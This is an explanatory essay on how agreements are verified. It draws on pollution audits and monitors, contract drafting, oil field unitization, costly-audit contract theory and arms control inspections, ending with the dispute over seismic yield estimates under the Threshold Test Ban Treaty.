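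In these cases, the rule for missing data matters more than the quality of the instrument. Under the Acid Rain Program, which caps sulphur dioxide from American power plants, the EPA fills gaps with the highest recent value once too much data is missing. Zou told Resources for the Future, a research institute, that this gives plants a strong incentive not to skip readings and that they report very reliably. The English rule on sewage samples created the opposite incentive by counting a missing sample as a pass. In Gujarat, around three plants in ten submitted no audit in a typical year, and the results suggest that the dirtiest plants were more likely not to submit one.

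Automatic monitors can't be bribed, but the people who maintain them might be. In China, the government assigns private firms to operate monitoring stations outside their home cities. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that cities award contracts to the firms that run their monitors, and that air pollution drops visibly around the signing. The practice appears among officials young enough to be promoted but not among those aged 58 and over. If the drop is in the readings rather than in the pollution itself, automation stopped city officials from altering the figures themselves but gave them a reason to seek favor with the firms that maintain the monitors. The firm is then in much the same position as the Gujarat auditor before the reform.

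### More inspections, few penalties

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment that the Gujarat researchers ran alongside the audit reform, on the regulator's own inspections. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments, the regulator guaranteed each plant in the treatment group one inspection in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The inspectors could not choose where the extra visits went, and plants in the group received more than twice as many inspections as the others.

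Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that the extra visits produced about twice as many citations, which are legal notices that a plant must answer. But the visits did not uncover more extreme polluters or lead to more of the costly penalties, which the regulator reserved for extreme cases. A typical inspection therefore cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as one in the comparison group, and because treatment plants were inspected twice as often, the total cost per plant was roughly the same in both groups.

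When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went where they expected to find problems. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those they thought dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model fitted to the data, Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit the regulator chose led to three times as much clean-up as a randomly assigned one. Inspectors should still keep the date of a visit unpredictable, but choosing plants at random wastes most of the visits when plants differ as much as these did.

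The regulator's information was still poor, and the model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. This fits the result of the audit reform. Truthful audits gave the regulator information about every plant that submitted one, including the very dirty plants it was prepared to punish, whereas many of the extra inspections confirmed small violations it was going to ignore. It isn't clear that the regulator used the better audits. Before the experiment its review of audits was mostly a formality, and the plants may have cleaned up because they expected it to start reading them. If it never did, the improvement would probably fade.

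### Which effects the studies can separate

A direct signal can make detection more likely, leave less to argue about, and make it easier for the authorities to respond. The evidence is best on detection. The Danish letters changed only what taxpayers expected about an audit, not the tax law, the penalties or the kind of evidence, and people declared more income.

The Gujarat experiments show indirectly that the regulator's response to violations matters too, since plants reacted to better information where heavy penalties were likely and hardly at all elsewhere. But the researchers didn't vary the penalties at random. The dirtiest plants, which were likely to face heavy penalties, may also have been able to cut pollution most cheaply, for example by running equipment they already owned. A regulator could test this by announcing that it would also punish small violations at some randomly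 chosen plants.

None of the studies isolates the effect on disputes. When an employer reports a salary, the tax authority is more likely to notice a false return, the taxpayer has less room to argue, and the authority can correct the bill without a long inquiry. These changes happen together, so the Danish data can't separate their effects. The same is true of the automatic monitors in China. Zou's only related evidence is that states which had contested earlier EPA decisions were more likely to time their warnings to the monitoring schedule. Those states may simply have more staff who know the rules and can use that knowledge for lawsuits or for gaming the schedule.

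Testing whether prior agreement reduces disputes would require varying that agreement while keeping monitoring accuracy the same. Two groups of plants could have identical monitors, with only one group settling in advance how to calibrate them, what to do about missing readings and which readings count as violations. If penalties then came sooner and with fewer appeals in that group, better detection could not explain the difference.

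## Writing terms that can be checked

Besides agreeing beforehand how to read the evidence, the parties decide what to promise. The two factories could each promise to "take reasonable care of the river" or to keep the ammonia in their discharge below 10 milligrams per litre. The ammonia limit is much easier to check, but it covers less and takes longer to negotiate.

### Spending on drafting or on lawsuits

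Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, treat how precisely to write a term as a choice about when to spend money. A precise term costs more to draft, because the parties have to foresee what might happen and agree on what each should do in response. A vague term costs more to enforce. If a contract requires a widget that weighs ten pounds, a court only has to decide whose evidence of the weight to believe. If the widget must be "merchantable", the court also has to decide how much weight matters compared with other qualities.

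Scott and Triantis report that 17% of the 24,965 contracts in an American database used the phrase "best efforts" and 53% used the word "reasonable", although many economists had predicted that parties would avoid terms that a court can't easily verify. Their explanation is that parties pay for drafting in every contract, but pay for enforcement only if there is a dispute, and then only for the circumstances that arose.

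Suppose drafting the vague duty costs the factories 2 in total and drafting the ammonia limit costs them 8. A trial over a claim of 100 would cost them 50 under the vague duty and 10 under the limit. These are the trial costs from the earlier litigation example when spending affected the outcome strongly and weakly, respectively.

| | Reasonable care | 10 mg limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2 | 8 |
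| Trial, both sides | 50 | 10 |
| Expected total, 5% chance of trial | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Expected total, 30% chance of trial | 17 | 11 |

The limit is cheaper once the chance of a trial is above 15%. But it may become unsuitable, for example if a long drought leaves too little water to dilute the ammonia. If there is a 10% chance of that happening and it would cost the factories 40, the limit is cheaper only when the chance of a trial is above 25%. A court that applied "reasonable care" could take the drought into account.

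Eastern Air Lines ran into trouble with a precise term. It agreed to buy jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to a crude oil price listed in a trade publication, which anyone could look up. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation kept the listed price from following the market, and the court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis point out that the parties could have added "any other appropriate index" to the contract.

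When a contract term is vague, a court can choose afterwards how to measure compliance. The brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine brand from another brewer for a price that included 50 cents on each barrel sold over six years, and promised to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of two similar brewers. Franchise contracts often include this kind of comparison from the start, by requiring an outlet to sell as much as similar outlets do.

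A court judges with hindsight, but the parties know their own business better. Scott and Triantis argue that hindsight helps most if the uncertainty has cleared up by the time a party has to act. A factory manager who adjusts treatment every morning can see that there is a drought and guess what a court would call reasonable. A manager who chose the size of the treatment plant ten years earlier could not have known about the drought, so the vague duty gave little guidance.

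Even a precise term can be hard to enforce. In another of their examples, a seller saves $200 by using ordinary veneer on a widget instead of the premium veneer the seller promised, and owes $400 if a court finds a breach. By the trial, the buyer has used the widget and the experts disagree about its original condition. The seller will still keep the promise if the court finds a breach 75% of the time when the seller cheats and less than 25% of the time when the seller doesn't. This follows from the earlier condition (q − p)F ≥ g, with F = $400 and g = $200.

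### Sharing an oil field

American oil firms show how much can be lost when a quantity can't be checked. An oil reservoir often lies under land with many owners, who lease drilling rights to different firms. Under the "rule of capture", oil belongs to whoever pumps it out. Since oil flows underground, each firm drills many wells and pumps quickly to get the oil before its neighbours do. Fast pumping releases the natural gas that pushes oil to the surface, which leaves much of the oil trapped.

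The firms can avoid this waste by unitizing the field, so that one firm runs it and all of them share the costs and revenue. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite a trade estimate that early unitization would recover two to five times as much oil from fields driven by dissolved gas. Another estimate put the cost of unnecessary wells in the East Texas field alone at over $200 million by 1937.

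To unitize an oil field, the firms have to agree on each one's share, which depends on how much its lease is worth. They fix the shares permanently, because once one firm runs the whole field, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from. In a companion article, *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) traced the failure of these negotiations mainly to the firms' unequal information about the value of their leases.

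Everybody can count wells and add up past output, but the amount of oil still underground depends on the rock's thickness, porosity (how much of it is empty space) and pressure, which engineers have to estimate from a few wells. In negotiations over the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of porosity differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Each firm also had private records of its own lease, but the others knew it could misrepresent them.

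A firm that thought the others had undervalued its lease could stay out of the agreement and hope that later production would prove it right. The richest leases were the hardest to value, so their owners had the most reason to wait. Small firms had more reason to wait than large ones, because a large firm's gain on one lease was likely to be offset by losses on its others. Estimates of lease values converged as the oil ran out, so firms typically agreed late in a field's life, after they had lost much of the benefit of agreeing.

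Negotiators therefore turned to measures that anyone could check. Oil & Gas Journal's *Unitization Formulas Need Scrutiny* lists the number of usable wells, recent output and total output to date among the common elements of sharing formulas, alongside estimates of recoverable oil. Well counts and past output partly reflect how much a firm has already drilled and pumped, so they are an imperfect guide to how much oil is left. Firms still argued about which measures to use and how much weight to give each.

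Often the firms did not agree at all. Attempts to unitize all of the 71,000-acre Slaughter field in west Texas failed, and the firms ended up with 28 separate operating areas. To stop oil from moving between these areas, they drilled 427 wells along the boundaries and pumped water into them, at a cost of about $156 million. The wells were not needed for production. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) examines output quotas, another response to the race to pump.

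Agreement was far more common on federal land, which made up most of Wyoming's oil land.

| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time of agreement | Before anyone finds oil | After the field is developed | After the field is developed |
| Consent needed | Majority | 63%, by acreage | Everyone |
| Output from fully unitized fields, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| Output from fully unitized fields, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

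On federal land, firms usually unitized an area before drilling and shared costs and revenue by acreage. Acreage is a poor measure of how much oil a lease holds, but before drilling nobody had a better one or knew whom it would favour. The rules also corrected the worst errors by giving a lease a share only once drilling had shown that its part of the area could produce commercially.

The federal government offered other incentives, such as longer leases and an exemption from a cap on the acreage a firm could hold. But the same incentives applied to older federal fields that firms had developed before trying to unitize, where negotiations dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas. Wyoming's largest field, discovered in 1917, was not unitized until 1939. This comparison suggests that the timing of negotiations mattered more than the incentives.

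### Why a cruder measure can be better

Suppose two firms have leases of equal size on an oil field that is worth 100 if one firm runs it and 60 if they race to pump it. Firm A's engineers think 70% of the oil is under A's lease, while firm B's engineers think 60% is under B's. If the firms agree to share the value according to reserves, A will claim 70 and B will claim 60, which adds up to more than the field is worth.

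If the firms share by acreage, each gets 50. A expects 42 from a race (70% of 60) and B expects 36, so both prefer to sign. If A's engineers are right, the acreage rule gives 20 of A's fair share to B, but it doesn't reduce the total. If the firms instead argue about reserves for nine years, and each year of racing wastes a tenth of the 40 they could gain from cooperating, they will lose 36.

The crude measure has limits. A firm that was sure it held more than 83% of the oil would do better by racing than by taking half. Firms are rarely this confident before drilling, but some are afterwards. A firm may also refuse a deal that would benefit it because it hopes for a better one. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* reports a bargaining experiment modelled on these negotiations, and also concludes that imperfect information shapes the sharing rules and undermines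 the contracts.

### Checking only some reports

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what contract parties should write when one of them knows a fact that the others can learn only through a paid audit. In his model, one party has an uncertain income that only it can see, and it can pay for an audit to prove its income to the other party.

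The party must owe the same amount for every report that doesn't lead to an audit, because otherwise it would always give the one that cost it least. It must also owe less when it is audited, even counting the cost of the audit, or it would never ask for one. Townsend found that, under fairly general conditions, the best contract of this kind requires a fixed payment when income is high and an audit when income is low. A loan works this way, since the lender looks into the borrower's finances only if the borrower defaults.

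In an invented example, an investor needs to receive an average of 40 from a project that is equally likely to earn 20, 60 or 100. An audit costs the owner 6. The investor could take two-thirds of the earnings, or ask for a fixed payment of 53 and, if the owner can't pay, take whatever is left after the audit.

| Project earns | Investor gets under profit-sharing | Investor gets under fixed payment |
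|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3 (audit) | 14 (audit) |
| 60 | 40 (audit) | 53 |
| 100 | 66.7 | 53 |
| Average cost of audits | 4 | 2 |

The fixed payment halves the cost of audits but leaves the owner with more risk. An owner who earned 60 would keep 7, compared with 14 under profit-sharing.

Townsend also showed that random audits can cost less. Suppose an owner who reports 20 hands over everything if there is no audit, and loses everything if an audit shows the report was false. The investor then has to audit only about 81% of low reports, and the average cost falls from 2 to 1.6. The saving is small because an owner who lies can't lose more than the project earned. With heavier penalties, audits could be much rarer.

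By the same logic, the excuses to check are those that reduce what a party owes, such as an English sewage operator's claim that frost disrupted its treatment.

### Which signals belong in the agreement

Under the general rule in Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), a contract should depend on an additional signal if, and only if, that signal reveals something about a party's conduct that the existing signals do not. In the notation used here, if x is the existing signal and y the new one, the parties should leave y out only if ℓ(x, y) = ℓ(x) for every value of y, so that y never changes the strength of the evidence.

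A signal can pass this test even if it reveals nothing on its own. Suppose the river is already dirty when it reaches the factory on 20% of days. Samples taken below the outfall are then high on 20% of days if the factory complies and on 80% if it cheats. A penalty of 1.67 for each high sample deters the factory from cheating to gain 1, but an honest factory loses 0.33 per period on average.

Suppose the factories also test the water above the outfall. The factory can't affect this reading, so by itself it is no evidence of cheating. But if the factory pays only when the water is clean above the outfall and dirty below, an honest factory never pays and a cheating one pays on 60% of days, so a penalty of 1.67 is still enough to deter cheating. A second copy of the same laboratory report would fail Holmström's test because it would add nothing to the first.

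Holmström's rule assumes that the new signal is free and that the parties agree on what it means. The porosity estimates in the Prentice field carried information about how much oil each lease held, but they helped delay a deal for nine years. The rule is therefore safer when applied only to signals that both sides already accept.

### How measurable terms can backfire

Parties often measure something close to what they want because they can't measure the thing itself. Scott and Triantis quote the economist Oliver Hart, who explained that the royalties on one of his books depended on its sales because neither he nor the publisher could have proved its quality in court. Sales may well not reflect quality, and an author paid by sales has less reason to work on a chapter that few buyers will notice.

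Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a person has several tasks and only some are measurable, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Suppose a treatment worker spends ten hours a day removing ammonia and metals, and h hours spent on either pollutant bring a benefit of 20h − h². Five hours on each bring a total benefit of 150. If the factory is fined only for ammonia, and the worker therefore spends all ten hours on it, the benefit falls to 100.

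The fine is still worthwhile if the factory would otherwise do little. In this example, it does harm only if the worker would otherwise have spent more than about six hours a day on treatment, split evenly. Holmström and Milgrom suggested weakening the rewards for measured tasks or assigning hard-to-measure tasks to other people.

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Jacques Crémer, 1995) shows that better information can also weaken a threat to end a relationship. Suppose half of all suppliers are competent. A competent supplier fails to deliver 10% of the time if it works hard and 50% of the time if it doesn't, while an incompetent one fails 80% of the time. After a failure, a buyer who knows nothing else should think there is at most about a 38% chance that the supplier is competent. The buyer therefore switches to a new supplier, which has a 50% chance of being competent. The threat of losing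 the buyer gives a competent supplier a reason to work hard. A buyer who knew the supplier was competent would have less reason to switch after a failure, so the threat would be weaker.

If the buyer inspects the supplier and finds it competent, the buyer will keep it even after a failure, so the supplier can put in less effort. Learning about the supplier's ability does this harm when the buyer can't commit to switching. Information about the supplier's effort would have strengthened the threat to switch. The factories face a similar temptation, because one that knows its neighbour is usually reliable may prefer to overlook a violation.

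### Why better enforcement can delay a deal

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out another drawback. The longer an agreement is likely to last, the more its terms matter, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. The firms sharing an oil field had this problem too, since they could never revise their shares.

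Suppose the factories are choosing between two versions of their agreement. One gives the upstream factory 4 a year and the downstream factory 2, and the other does the reverse. Until one side gives way, both get 0, so a factory that holds out gives up the 2 a year it could have by conceding. If the interest rate is 5% and the agreement will last for ever, the better terms bring an extra 2 a year for ever, which is worth 40 today. Holding out is then worthwhile if the other side has at least a 5% chance of giving way each year (2 divided by 40).

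Now suppose that poor monitoring makes the agreement break down every five years on average, after which the factories have to negotiate again. The better terms are then worth only 8, and holding out makes sense only if the other side has at least a 25% chance of giving way each year.

| | Lasts for ever | Breaks down about every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning the better terms | 40 | 8 |
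| Yearly chance that each side gives way, in equilibrium | 5% | 25% |
| Average wait for an agreement | 10 years | 2 years |

Better verification would therefore lengthen the wait from two years to ten. In this example, the factories would end up no better or worse off, because the weaker agreement brings another two-year wait each time it breaks down, which cancels out the advantage of its shorter first wait. The example also assumes that the factories cannot compromise. If they could agree on 3 each, they would have no reason to wait, so an obvious and fair middle option is valuable.

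### What to settle in advance

The factories can settle the main details before either discharges anything, when neither knows which rules will favour it. They should first decide who measures the discharges. The laboratory's income should not depend on the results, so both factories could pay it through a joint fund, much as the Gujarat reform did for auditors. If a factory causes a sample to be missed by blocking access or stopping its flow, the agreement should count the missing sample against that factory.

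They also need to specify the method, including where the laboratory takes samples, how it analyses them and how it chooses the dates at random. If it samples both above and below the outfall, the factory could be presumed responsible when the river is clean above and dirty below. Scott and Triantis describe a similar rule for goods that pass from one carrier to another. If the goods were sound when the first carrier received them and damaged when the last one delivered them, the law presumes that the last carrier did the damage unless it can prove otherwise. The agreement should also name a replacement method in case the original stops working, as happened to the price index in the Eastern case.

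The margin for error is how far over the limit a reading must be to count as a violation. Suppose a single sample has a standard error of 1 milligram per litre, and the factories will accept a 5% chance that a factory discharging exactly at the limit of 10 is wrongly found in violation. A single reading must then exceed 11.6, which catches a factory discharging at 12 about 64% of the time. If the laboratory averages four independent samples, the threshold falls to 10.8 and the chance of catching that factory rises to 99%. A factory discharging at 10.5 would still go undetected about three times in four. If the river can't tolerate more than 10, the factories could set the limit at 9.2, so that a four-sample average above about 10 counts as a violation.

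The factories could also name an arbitrator in advance and restrict most disputes to whether the laboratory followed the agreed method. This would leave less room for rival experts than appointing a joint expert after a dispute has begun. The arbitrator should have explicit power to adjust the limit in circumstances nobody foresaw, such as the drought. The agreement would then combine a precise rule with a vague one that is narrower than a general duty of reasonable care.

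Finally, the agreement should fix the response to a violation in advance. If each factory leaves a deposit with the laboratory, a violation can trigger a payment to the neighbour without anyone deciding whether to forgive it, which avoids Crémer's problem. Paying the neighbour also preserves the value that a break in cooperation would destroy. With four samples, a payment of about 1.1 would be enough to deter a factory from gaining 1 by discharging at 12, compared with about 1.7 with one sample. A factory that didn't top up its deposit after a payment would be excluded from the agreement.

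## Arms control and the risk that inspections reveal too much

The factories can let a laboratory sample their discharge because a water sample reveals little except what is in the water. But an inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and what else the base holds, which would help in an attack. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it is keeping the agreement.

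Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspections can reveal too much. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by negotiating. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

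### A deal without inspections

In their model, two states bargain over something worth 1 per period. One, the arming state, can secretly try to build a new weapon. Each attempt costs it k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once and lets the arming state demand a larger share. The other state, its rival, can respond at any time with a war or an arms race, which ends the bargaining and destroys some of the value. If an attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability q.

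In a deal, the arming state does not build the weapon and the rival gives it a larger share in return. If the rival detects an attempt, both go back to what they would have had without a deal. Let S be the total amount by which the deal makes the two better off, and let T be how much more the arming state would get with the weapon than without a deal. The two can make a deal without inspections if, and only if,

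δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλT − k.

The right-hand side is what the arming state expects to gain from one secret attempt. The left-hand side is the most it can expect to lose. The rival can offer at most S for compliance, and the arming state loses this if the attempt succeeds or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it.

For example, suppose δ is 0.99, so the whole prize is worth 100. Without a deal the rival attacks, leaving itself with 45 and the arming state with 40, so S is 15. The weapon would raise the arming state's share to 80, so T is 40. An attempt costs 1 and succeeds one time in five. The rival must then detect at least 33% of failed attempts. If attempts succeeded only one time in ten, 11% would be enough, which is why weapons that take years to build are easier to limit.

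### A deal with inspections

Suppose the rival's spies and satellites detect only 10% of attempts to cheat. Inspectors could raise that figure, but what they learn would also help the rival in a war. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet two conditions. The first, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is the inequality above with a higher detection probability q. Its payoffs also change, because the rival could now punish cheating by attacking while the arming state is open to inspection.

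The second is the security requirement. The rival must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If A is what the rival would get by attacking an open state, W is what the arming state would get once armed, and V is what it would get without a deal, the condition is

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

In the example, the arming state could always expel the inspectors and start building, which would be worth about 47 to it. The deal must give it at least that much, leaving at most 53 for the rival. If inspections raise the value of an attack from 45 to more than 53, the rival will prefer attacking to any deal the arming state would accept.

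The table is based on the assumption that each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection shifts a fixed amount of the value of a war from the arming state to its rival.

| Value shifted per 10 points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest rate that is safe for the arming state | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 38% | 90% | Yes |
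| 2 | 45% | 50% | Just |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | No |

The first row illustrates one of their main results. If inspections carry no military risk, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, and it need not be perfect. With perfect monitoring, a rival would see an attempt to arm at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. The deal therefore makes neither side less secure, and it saves both the cost of arming. The result holds even for a decisive weapon. If the weapon would give the arming state 99 of the 100, a detection rate of 65% would still deter it. The result requires that the rival can react quickly, so that a single attempt is unlikely to succeed.

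In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and let each inspect the other. The results are similar, but there is no deal if inspections pose a severe risk to either state.

### What happens if the monitor can be wrong

The signal in this model can miss an attempt but never appears without one, so there are no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain without changing their results qualitatively. In the example, though, the effect is large. If an honest state faced a 1% chance per period of a false alarm that ended the deal for good, the value of the deal would fall by half, from 15 to 7.5, and the rival would have to detect 92% of attempts instead of 33%. At a false alarm rate of 2%, no detection rate would be high enough to sustain the deal.

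False alarms do so much damage in this model because the only possible response is a war or an arms race, whereas real governments can ask for an explanation first. The model also leaves no room for disputes about what a reading means, because any signal counts as proof of guilt. It therefore explains why states refuse inspections better than it explains why they quarrel over the results.

### Saddam Hussein's palaces

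Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had already hidden much of its nuclear and biological work. Inspectors learned of some of it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

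The United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal safety. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and in captured recordings his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

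This is good evidence that Iraq feared what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the war would not have happened without this problem is harder to support. They argue that inspectors could have satisfied the United States because the Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly, but that search took place after the invasion had removed the government. They also assume in their model that each side knows how much inspections would harm the other. American leaders largely did not know this, and they took Iraq's refusal as a sign of guilt, although a regime that feared a coup would have refused whether or not it had weapons.

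### Battleships, silos and a factory gate

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties included no inspections, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Conscripts and civilian aircraft could quickly become soldiers and bombers, and France wanted inspectors to check any limits on them.

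Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how short of military supplies it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and ministers feared that France would see that the guarantee was worthless. Inspections can expose a weakness to allies as well as to enemies.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of American and Soviet missiles and bombers, with inspections on both sides' territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either. By 1972 both countries could count missile silos from space, and they signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I, without inspections. The agreement limited silos and submarine launch tubes instead of missiles, because satellites could see launchers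 but could not reliably count the missiles.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but backed away when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

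One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, missiles whose first stages were identical. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate to tell the two apart by measuring the second stage, without opening the container. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls this kind of limit on what a monitor collects "demonstrable control". But a state may have to reveal how its sensor works to prove that the sensor records nothing more.

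These cases fit the theory well, but the evidence for how risky inspections were comes mostly from what officials thought at the time. In the INF case, Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1980s that inspections were less dangerous than they had believed, but they also wanted better relations with the United States, which may have influenced that judgment. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share shows how important the cases are, but not how much less countries would have spent if inspections had carried no military risk.

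### Is domestic politics the real obstacle?

Many Cold War historians blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control, because hawks in the US Senate or the Soviet army could block an agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks mainly demanded stricter monitoring, and that leaders could have agreed to it if it had been safe.

That answers the hawks who sincerely wanted more monitoring, but not everyone who called for it was sincere. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. In 1986 the chief of the Soviet General Staff objected that inspectors would see how disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. Coe and Vaynman describe this as a threat to the military's reputation at home, with little effect on the balance of power. Their model treats each state as a single decision-maker,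 so it cannot account for an army's wish to avoid embarrassment.

Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval in one country can make an agreement more likely, because other countries become less sure what it will do. Rivals who expected each other to cheat may decide cooperation is worth trying if they can inspect closely. Friendly states that relied on informal understandings may want a written agreement with some exchange of information.

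In an invented example, a state gains 3 from an agreement if the other side is honest. If the other side cheats, the state loses 6 without monitoring, 3 if the two exchange reports and 1 with inspections. Whether or not the other side cheats, reports reduce the state's payoff by 0.4 and inspections reduce it by 0.9, including the risk of revealing secrets. The table shows the state's expected gain from an agreement, compared with 0 for no agreement.

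| Chance that the other side will cheat | Informal understanding | Exchange of reports | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **2.1** | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | **1.4** | 1.3 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −0.4 | **0.1** |
| 90% | −5.1 | −2.8 | −1.5 |

A state that thinks the other side is 90% likely to cheat won't sign an arms control agreement. If new leaders on the other side lower that estimate to 50%, the state will sign, but only with inspections. A state that thinks cheating is only 10% likely does without a formal agreement, and starts exchanging reports with the other side if its estimate rises to 20%.

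Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that doubts on both sides probably helped produce the INF Treaty. American officials were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders wanted to cooperate, and Soviet advisers were studying President Reagan's political troubles at home. This argument is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's explanation of which agreements are possible, because it helps explain when states try for one.

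### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Nearly all military technology has a civilian counterpart. A technology is harder to limit when outsiders can't easily tell the two versions apart, because they then need closer inspections, and when it is widely used, because those inspections reveal more about the inspected state's other activities.

| | In narrow use | In wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after about 1970: limits with or without inspections | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or on restricted inspections |
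| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear materials: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites: almost no limits |

Nuclear inspections are intrusive, but a visit to a civilian power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany negotiated over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it worried that inspections would allow industrial espionage, but not that they would expose its wider defences.

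Anti-satellite weapons are among the hardest to control. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban them. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Inspections could have helped, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about its military and civilian satellites. Artificial intelligence is widely used, and its military and civilian forms are also hard to tell apart.

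SALT I may also have succeeded because Soviet missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spaceflight and for missiles. By the early 1970s, it kept its missiles in silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known pads. Satellite cameras improved over the same years, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

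### Measuring a bomb from another continent

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for many years, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976.

American officials estimated the yield (explosive power) of Soviet tests from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres. They converted the magnitude of the waves into a yield with a formula that relied heavily on tests in Nevada. But the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of a wave's energy than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A test in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than a Nevada test of the same yield.

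The size of the correction mattered a lot because, on a typical scale, magnitude rises by only about 0.75 when the yield is ten times larger. The table shows how a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would look if analysts corrected for only part of the difference between the two sites.

| Part of the difference left uncorrected | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 kilotons |
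| 0.1 magnitude units | about 200 kilotons |
| 0.2 magnitude units | about 280 kilotons |
| 0.3 magnitude units | about 380 kilotons |

In 1977 the US government accepted that the two sites differed but adopted a correction that critics considered too small. Newspapers reported Soviet tests well above the limit, and the Reagan administration later called several of them a "likely violation". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of withholding the facts. The Reagan administration refused to ratify the treaty until the Soviet Union agreed to better verification.

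Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that the US government had overestimated Soviet yields by failing to account properly for geology, and that its claims of Soviet cheating were wrong. Methods that did not depend on the disputed correction for geology gave similar results. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

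More tests could not have settled this argument, because the wrong correction inflates every estimate in the same way. Random error could also make a permitted test look like a breach. If estimates are usually right to within a factor of two, about three in ten tests of 125 kilotons will appear to exceed 150. According to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two governments allowed for error in predicting the yields of their own tests by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be a reason for consultation but not a violation.

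The two sides needed a test whose yield they could also measure by a non-seismic method. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed without making assumptions about rock on the other side of the world. They could then compare this result with the seismic estimate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that these experiments allowed each country's experts to assess the other's methods.

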